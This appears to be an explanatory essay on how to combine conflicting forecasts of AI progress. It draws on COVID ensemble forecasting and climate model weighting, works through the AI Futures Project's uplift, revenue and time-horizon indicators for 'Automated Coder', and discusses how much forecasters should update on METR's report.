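The combined forecast was only slightly better than the best individual model, but nobody knew in advance which model would be best. Cramer and colleagues compared 27 forecasts with a baseline, and nine did no better. The combined forecast was hardly ever the best for a particular place and week, but it was the only one in the top half more than 75% of the time.

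The combined forecast performed worst when the trend changed. The models generally predicted too few deaths while deaths were rising and too many while they were falling. Averaging couldn't remove an error that most of them shared, so the combined forecast had the same bias. In some waves, its 95% intervals contained fewer than 80% of the outcomes.

That weakness matters more for AI than the good average result. The Hub forecast one to four weeks ahead and got feedback every week from dozens of places. AI forecasts cover years, and much of the disagreement is about whether the trend will change. If most of the combined forecasts extend the same recent trend, their average will probably miss a slowdown or an acceleration too.

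### Climate models that run too hot

Climate scientists used to give every major model equal weight, a practice known as model democracy. This became hard to defend with the CMIP6 generation of models. Climate Foresight's *The “hot model” problem* quotes the climate scientist Zeke Hausfather as saying that about 20% of these models had very high climate sensitivity. They predicted that doubling atmospheric carbon dioxide would warm the planet by 5°C or more.

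In its sixth assessment, the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) stopped treating climate models' temperature projections as equally plausible. RealClimate (2021), a blog by climate scientists, wrote that the report had "finally buried" this practice, known as model democracy. The IPCC used evidence that included the distant past, observed surface temperatures, ocean heat and models of physical processes (Lange 2022, *Too Hot To Be True*) to produce what Carbon Brief's *How climate scientists should handle hot models* calls "assessed warming". *Climate simulations* (2022), a comment in *Nature*, urged other researchers to weight models in the same way.

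One of the studies behind the change was Sherwood and colleagues' *An Assessment of Earth's Climate Sensitivity Using Multiple Lines of Evidence* (2020). They assessed how well each possible sensitivity fits several kinds of evidence, rather than averaging models. *Assembling the climate story* lists physical feedbacks, the historical record and the ancient climate as lines of evidence, and stresses that they have to be independent.

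A made-up example shows how this differs from averaging. Suppose the models give a 20% chance of very high climate sensitivity, which is odds of 1 to 4. Suppose also that the historical record is half as likely if sensitivity is very high as if it isn't, and that the evidence from the ancient climate is a third as likely. If these two pieces of evidence are independent, we multiply the odds by 1/2 and by 1/3, which gives 1 to 24, or a 4% chance. Independent evidence about the same quantity can therefore produce a narrower distribution than any single source. This is how the IPCC's range for climate sensitivity could shrink even though the models' range had widened, as *A network-based constraint to evaluate climate sensitivity* reports.

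AI forecasters can borrow part of this method by testing an extrapolation against evidence that wasn't used to produce it, such as records of real work, and giving the extrapolation less weight if it fits that evidence badly. This works better for testing assumptions about the pace of progress than assumptions about thresholds, because the milestone has no precedent.

### When not to average

Forecasts of different targets shouldn't be averaged, because the average would not be a forecast of any of those targets. A forecast that assumes a condition should be weighted by the probability of that condition. For example, if a forecast assumes that governments don't slow AI down, its weight should be the probability that they don't, and the remaining weight should go to a forecast for the case in which they do.

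Sometimes the disagreement is the most useful result. In the example with A and B, the linear pool has one peak around 2028 and another around 2040. It gives only a 9% chance to the five years from 2031 to 2036, where quantile averaging puts 59%. Reporting just the linear pool's median of 2030 would hide this, and the median is also very unstable:

| Weight on A | Median of the linear pool | Chance by 2030 |
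|---|---|---|
| 60% | 2028.9 | 60% |
| 50% | 2030.0 | 50% |
| 40% | 2035.2 | 40% |

Moving 20 percentage points of weight from A to B delays the median by more than six years, while the chance by 2030 falls steadily from 60% to 40%. Nobody can justify weights on AI forecasts to within 20 points. It is more honest to report both peaks, the weight on each, and the assumption that separates them.

The forecaster can also use that assumption to decide what to watch. If A predicts that the current trend will continue and B predicts that it will slow within a year, the next few measurements will help narrow down the date more than any choice of pooling rule.

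## A worked forecast from conflicting indicators

The AI Futures Project forecasts when Automated Coder will arrive by combining three indicators in one model. It publishes most of its assumptions and has revised its dates several times since late 2025, so outsiders can see which choices moved the forecast.

### How three indicators set one requirement

The AI Futures Model simulates the growth of effective compute and estimates how much a company needs to reach Automated Coder. The forecasters have no theory for calculating this requirement, so they infer it from trends in time horizons, revenue and coding uplift.

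In August 2026, the AI Futures Project put the best AI at 161 on the ECI, rising by 15 points a year. The forecasters assumed that every tenfold increase in effective compute adds the same number of points. The leading developer's revenue had grown tenfold for every 15 points, but they expected a slowdown and used five- to sevenfold growth a year. Suppose, for illustration, that Automated Coder arrives when the leading developer's annual revenue reaches $1 trillion, up from $65 billion today. Revenue then has to grow 15-fold. If revenue grows sixfold for every 15 points, this takes 23 more points, for an ECI of 184. At 15 points a year, that would take about a year and a half.

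The method for time horizons is similar. The forecasters choose the horizon that Automated Coder would need, then find the effective compute at which the trend reaches that horizon.

The model uses uplift to work out how capable AI must be to do all the coding without people. It contains a curve for the share of coding tasks that AI can do at each level of capability. The forecasters enter today's uplift and its current growth rate, which together determine the curve.

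The model produces a separate distribution of dates from each of three indicators (uplift, time horizons and revenue), then combines them in a linear pool, which is a weighted average. Each forecaster chooses the weights and gives uplift the most. Kokotajlo gave it 49.9%, according to figures from the model's website that a reader quotes on the AI Futures Project's blog.

Before the August results, Kokotajlo and colleagues had already said in the discussion of their April forecast that a solid trend in uplift would be much better than METR's trend, and that revenue might also work. This makes it less likely that they chose the new indicators because they liked the resulting dates.

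Adding indicators also reduced the model's dependence on one uncertain assumption. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) criticised the earlier version, which had 33 parameters and relied on time horizons alone. Changing one parameter, which sets whether successive doublings of the horizon get faster, could move the forecast date for Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049.

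Simple arithmetic shows why that parameter matters so much. In April, Kokotajlo's threshold was an 80% time horizon of one year, or about 2,000 working hours. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, had an 80% horizon of a little over one hour, about 11 doublings short. If the first doubling takes four months, the date depends on what happens to the others:

| Each further doubling takes | Wait | Date |
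|---|---|---|
| 10% less time than the last | 27 months | May 2028 |
| The same time | 44 months | October 2029 |
| 10% more time than the last | 74 months | April 2032 |

### Extrapolating uplift

Lifland and colleagues also offer a much simpler uplift model with only three inputs. It assumes that uplift minus one grows exponentially:

wait = doubling time × log2((uplift at target − 1) / (uplift now − 1))

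Kokotajlo's median estimates were an uplift of 2 in August 2026, a doubling time of five months and an uplift of 20 at the target. The excess over one has to grow from 1 to 19, which is 4.2 doublings, or 21 months. The table changes one input at a time:

| Uplift in August 2026 | Doubling time | Uplift at target | Automated Coder |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 months | 20 | May 2028 |
| 1.2 | 5 months | 20 | May 2029 |
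| 4 | 5 months | 20 | September 2027 |
| 2 | 3.5 months | 20 | November 2027 |
| 2 | 5 months | 32 | September 2028 |

The full model implies an uplift of 32 at the target. Kokotajlo used 20 because a company can let AI do some tasks less efficiently than people would. This choice moves the date by only about four months.

The forecast date depends much more on today's uplift. Starting values of 1.2 and 4 both come from published measurements, and they give dates 20 months apart. The two uplifts differ by a factor of 3.3, but by a factor of 15 once we subtract one from each.

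Forgetting to subtract 1 before interpolating can cause a large error, as it did in the group's forecast for *AI 2027*. In *Timelines Forecast*, Lifland and Jurkovic (2025) meant to interpolate how much AI would speed up progress on the way to full automation of coding. If the speed-up rises from 1.1 to 8.5, the halfway value should be 1.87, but their code didn't subtract the 1 and returned 3.06. The bug made one model's median about nine months earlier.

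The doubling time is based on Anthropic's staff surveys, where reported uplift rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months. The excess over 1 grew 12-fold, from 0.25 to 3, doubling about every two months. Lifland and colleagues lengthened this to 3.5 months because Claude Mythos Preview, the model in the later survey, was ahead of Anthropic's long-term trend. The two figures are also hard to compare because the first is a median among heavy users of Anthropic's coding tool and the second is a geometric mean from another survey.

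If staff exaggerated the excess by the same factor both times, the doubling time would be unaffected. But if they reported it accurately in the first survey and reported twice the true excess in the second, the true doubling time would be 4.9 months, almost exactly what Kokotajlo chose, instead of 3.5. His inputs imply heavy scepticism about the second survey. Counting back from an uplift of 2 in August gives 1.2 in September 2025, close to the first survey, but only 1.6 in April 2026, when staff reported 4.

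Even a perfect measurement of uplift might not show when Automated Coder arrives. A reader of the August update objected that a company would need evidence that AI can work without human coders, not just that it makes them faster. If people still do 5% of the coding work and AI does the rest instantly, uplift is 20, but a company that dismissed its engineers would never finish a project. The reply on the blog was that AI is gradually taking over more of the work until it can do everything, so uplift is a reasonable measure of how close AI is to that point. The model includes the same assumption, since its curve for the share of automated tasks eventually passes 100%. If AI remains unable to do a few tasks for years, the extrapolated date will be too early.

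### When three methods agree

In August the three indicators gave similar dates for Automated Coder. Kokotajlo was struck that they had "independently" agreed, as he had guessed the inputs without working out the dates, and this made him slightly more confident. Lifland, however, had seen the simple uplift model's results before he set his own uplift inputs, and the group acknowledges that its members may have unconsciously favoured numbers that fitted their existing views.

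The three methods are not statistically independent, because they all use the same forecast of effective compute. Suppose they put Automated Coder at 22, 24 and 26 ECI points above today's level. At 15 points a year, the waits are 18, 19 and 21 months. If progress slows to 10 points a year, the waits become 26, 29 and 31 months. The methods still agree closely, but each original date was eight to ten months too early.

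The close agreement among the three estimates suggests luck or shared assumptions at least as much as accuracy. Kokotajlo's uplift-based forecast had an 80% interval from November 2026 to May 2031, and three independent estimates with errors that large would usually have medians a year or more apart.

Kokotajlo added a fourth method, which stretches the dates in *AI 2027* to match the pace of events so far. It gives mid-2027 at 75% of the scenario's pace and early 2028 at 60%. But Kokotajlo helped write the scenario, and the method reuses some of the same evidence because the graded predictions include uplift and revenue. Uplift was far behind the other measures in that grading, partly because the group had lowered its estimate of how much AI was helping when the scenario began.

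The fourth method led Kokotajlo to move his forecast only one month earlier, a sensible response to evidence that overlaps so much.

### Three forecasters, one model

The August update gives three final forecasts that differ widely, even though the forecasters shared a model and discussed the same evidence. All three forecasts assume that AI develops as fast as is technically feasible.

| Forecaster | 10% quantile | Median | 90% quantile |
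|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

The three forecasters' 10% dates are five months apart, their medians about two years apart, and their 90% dates 40 years apart. They therefore nearly agree on how soon Automated Coder could plausibly arrive, and disagree mainly about how likely something the model leaves out is to cause a long delay.

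Kokotajlo made almost no adjustment to the model's output. Halstead thought its probabilities were too confident, and lowered the chance of Automated Coder by January 2030 from 70% to 60%, and by January 2035 from nearly 90% to 80%. Lifland moved the dates later to allow for mistakes in the model and for a possible shortage of training data.

Lifland's caution has some support from experience. In April 2025 his own median for a superhuman coder, a somewhat stronger milestone, was 2030, while the model at the time gave December 2028. He now thinks 2030 looks more accurate. The bug in the old code is the kind of mistake he was allowing for.

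In a forum discussion with Lifland and colleagues about the update, a reader pointed out that Lifland's and Kokotajlo's forecasts had not moved closer together as the dates approached. Lifland called this somewhat concerning. Much of the gap comes from disagreement about how far to trust the model, and averaging the three forecasts would hide that disagreement without resolving it.

### The revisions

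Since the first version of the current model, the medians for Automated Coder have moved as follows:

| Forecast | Kokotajlo | Lifland | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Late 2029 | Early 2032 | New model, three to five years later than the old one |
| April 2026 | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 | New METR data, shorter doubling times, lower threshold for Kokotajlo |
| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 | Uplift and revenue added |

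In April, Kokotajlo shortened his estimate of the current doubling time of METR's horizon from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland shortened his from 5.5 to 4.5. The August revision was smaller, about half a year for each of them, even though the method changed more.

On 10 November, five days after METR published its assessment of Anthropic, Lifland and colleagues made a much larger change. All of them now expected a superhuman AI researcher in 2027. In August, even Kokotajlo, the most bullish of the three, had given that milestone only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. The group names METR's report as the biggest single reason for the change.

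The group calculated from METR's estimates that AI was making progress 1.7 times as fast. It then went back to the futures its model had simulated in August and kept only those that matched a speed-up of 1.7 in November 2026. The median date for a superhuman AI researcher in those futures was February 2027.

Even in Kokotajlo's simulations, fewer than 4% of futures had reached that speed-up by November, so the filtered forecast relies on a small and unusual set. When the group also required a speed-up of 1.2 in May, the forecast date moved later, because AI's contribution was growing more slowly in the futures that remained. The group could not settle on why its model had been so wrong. If the model has the wrong structure, the few futures that matched METR's figure may have done so for the wrong reasons.

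Most of the group's simple extrapolations also give 2027, so the forecast doesn't depend only on the filtered model. However, several of them rely on data from Anthropic too, so they are not independent confirmation.

### Was the November update too large?

Filtering treats a speed-up of 1.7 as a fact. METR's range for the total acceleration was 1.3 to 3. If the total is 1.3 and AI causes 80% of it, AI's contribution is a factor of about 1.2. If the total is 2 but AI causes only half, the contribution is 1.4. Either figure would have been much more probable under the model than 1.7. METR also says that much of the evidence Anthropic redacted had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were very unsure how to combine it.

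A better approach is to treat the report as strong but imperfect evidence. For illustration, suppose a forecaster starts with a 4% chance that AI is speeding up progress by a factor of at least 1.7. How much the report should change that estimate depends on how much more likely METR was to publish such findings if the speed-up is real than if it isn't. Suppose also that a superhuman AI researcher has a 75% chance of arriving in 2027 if the speed-up is real and a 20% chance otherwise.

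| How many times as likely the report is if the speed-up is real | Chance the speed-up is real | Chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 29% | 36% |
| 25 | 51% | 48% |
| 100 | 81% | 64% |

The starting figure of 4% is also open to doubt, since it came from the model that the report contradicted. If the forecaster starts from 15% instead, a report ten times as likely with a real speed-up as without one gives a 64% chance that the speed-up is real and a 55% chance of the milestone in 2027.

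A large update was therefore reasonable. But to conclude that the milestone is likely in 2027, one has to believe that METR's report is very strong evidence or that the August model had been far too conservative. Outsiders can't easily judge how strong the report's evidence is because parts of it are redacted.

Mowshowitz agrees with the direction of the update but worries that some people now treat superintelligence in 2027 as the default. Mowshowitz also complains that forecasters should have updated sooner, which is a fair criticism of the size of the jump. A forecaster who had expected METR to find a substantial speed-up would have updated earlier and more gradually, and would have learned less from the report.

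Davidson (2026) argues in *Updates from METR report* that the report is strong evidence that AI will soon automate AI research, but only moderate evidence that progress will then keep accelerating until it produces superintelligence. Sustained acceleration requires a feedback loop in which better models do more research work, the extra work produces more progress, and that progress produces still better models. The recent speed-up shows that a shortage of computing power for experiments hasn't stopped the loop so far, but a shortage could still slow it later.

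Davidson also notes that someone who doubts AI's role in the speed-up still has to explain why progress became faster. If progress became easier for another reason, such as a better training method, that also brings the milestones closer.

The report did not persuade everyone to expect the milestones soon. *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026) describes a late-November conversation in which Kokotajlo and Ege Erdil discussed the chance of a rapid acceleration producing AI more competent than any human expert before 2029. Kokotajlo put it above 50% and Erdil at about 20%. Erdil's median forecast for full automation is 2040.

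### An illustrative forecast

The following forecast of Automated Coder is meant to show the method, not to predict a date. It starts in early December 2026 and assumes no deliberate slowdown. Each indicator gets a threshold and a growth rate, which together determine the median:

| Indicator | Assumptions | 10% quantile | Median | 90% quantile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uplift | From 2 in August to 20, excess doubles every five months | June 2027 | May 2028 | June 2030 |
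| Revenue of the leading developer | From $65 billion in August to $1 trillion, triples every year | May 2027 | February 2029 | October 2037 |
| 50% time horizon | From 40 hours to 8,000, doubles every four months | October 2027 | July 2029 | September 2034 |

The time horizon threshold is high because tasks in METR's suite are tidier than real projects. Revenue grows more slowly here than in the AI Futures Model because growth usually slows at large companies and OpenAI's revenue was flat in the autumn.

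The waits follow lognormal distributions, which are symmetrical on a logarithmic scale. We divide the median wait by a factor to get the 10% quantile and multiply it by the same factor to get the 90% quantile. The factor is 2.5 for uplift, 3 for time horizons and 5 for revenue. Revenue gets the widest range because its threshold is the hardest to justify.

The next table shows the forecasts combined with equal weights, using a linear pool and quantile averaging, first with every indicator and then with one left out at a time. The ranges run from the 10th to the 90th percentile.

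| Indicators used | Linear pool: median | Linear pool: range | Quantile averaging: median | Quantile averaging: range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three | November 2028 | July 2027 – January 2034 | December 2028 | July 2027 – April 2034 |
| Without uplift | May 2029 | July 2027 – December 2035 | April 2029 | July 2027 – March 2036 |
| Without revenue | October 2028 | August 2027 – September 2032 | December 2028 | August 2027 – July 2032 |
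| Without time horizons | July 2028 | June 2027 – August 2033 | September 2028 | June 2027 – February 2034 |

The pooling rule changes the median by two months at most, because the three distributions overlap so much. Dropping an indicator matters more. Without uplift, the linear pool's median is nearly six months later, and without time horizons, it is more than three months earlier. Dropping revenue hardly affects the median, but it makes the 90% quantile 16 months earlier, because revenue contributes much of the long tail.

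A single uncertain input can affect the forecast more than a whole indicator. If uplift in August was 4 instead of 2, the linear pool's median moves earlier, from November 2028 to June 2028. If it was 1.3, the median moves to March 2029. Choosing between these two survey results shifts the combined date by nine months, even though uplift has only a third of the weight.

None of these tests would reveal an error that all three indicators share. If slower progress made every wait 50% longer, the median would move to October 2029, almost a year later than in the base case. Dropping any one indicator moves it less. It would be reasonable to report a median of late 2028 with an 80% range from mid-2027 to the mid-2030s, and to name a general slowdown as the main risk to the forecast.

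### Keeping the forecast up to date

A forecaster should fix the weights and thresholds, and write down the reasons for them, before calculating any dates. It is easy to find good reasons for a change once one knows which way it would move the forecast. For example, public attention to AI lagged far behind the *AI 2027* scenario. In the forum discussion, someone on the project's side suggested that they should perhaps have left this measure out, since attention doesn't affect how fast AI improves. The argument is sound, but it would have been more convincing before the results were in, because leaving the measure out would also have brought the forecast date forward.

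The list of graded predictions should stay the same too. Between February and August, the group stopped grading old predictions about benchmarks and compute. The estimated pace rose over the same period, and a reader can't tell how much of the rise came from events and how much from the new list. Publishing the result for both lists would have solved this.

The forecaster should log each revision with the old date, the new date and the cause. New data, a different threshold, a change of method and a corrected mistake should each have their own line. When several things change together, the forecaster can apply them one by one and record the resulting date after each step. In the illustrative forecast, an entry might read: "Uplift in August revised from 2 to 1.3 after a new survey; median moved from November 2028 to March 2029." If later evidence discredits the survey, the log shows which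 change to undo.

The April update comes close to this standard because it lists four reasons for the change, but it doesn't show how many months each one contributed.

The forecast should also include questions that will have answers within months. One example is whether METR will report a 50% time horizon of at least 110 hours by the end of June 2027. The horizon should be near 150 hours by then if it doubles every four months and near 84 hours if it doubles every seven, so the answer will help distinguish between the two growth rates. Readers of the August update proposed questions about Anthropic's quarterly revenue and US unemployment.

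The Brier score is a standard way to score such forecasts. It is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, with 1 for yes and 0 for no, so lower is better. If the answer to the METR question is yes, a forecaster who said 70% scores 0.09 and one who said 30% scores 0.49. One question is little evidence of a forecaster's skill, so the forecaster needs dozens, and they should not all depend on the same new model. Each question should also name the source that will settle it. A question about whether AI has sped up progress by a factor of 1.7 would be useless without one, since experts still dispute METR's figure.

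Some of Kokotajlo and Erdil's predictions for 2027 are easy to check. Erdil expects AI that can beat any video game on Steam, an online games shop, and can control robots that fold laundry at roughly human speed. Kokotajlo expects superintelligence. If it doesn't arrive, that will count against his forecast, but he will learn little about whether he was wrong by one year or ten. He would learn more from questions about what AI should be able to do by mid-2027 if he is right.

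Questions about thresholds are harder to write, but one promising measure, suggested by a reader of the blog, is how much coding experience people have at small companies that successfully ship software. If more and more of these companies had no experienced programmers, it would show that AI can replace coders as well as speed them up.
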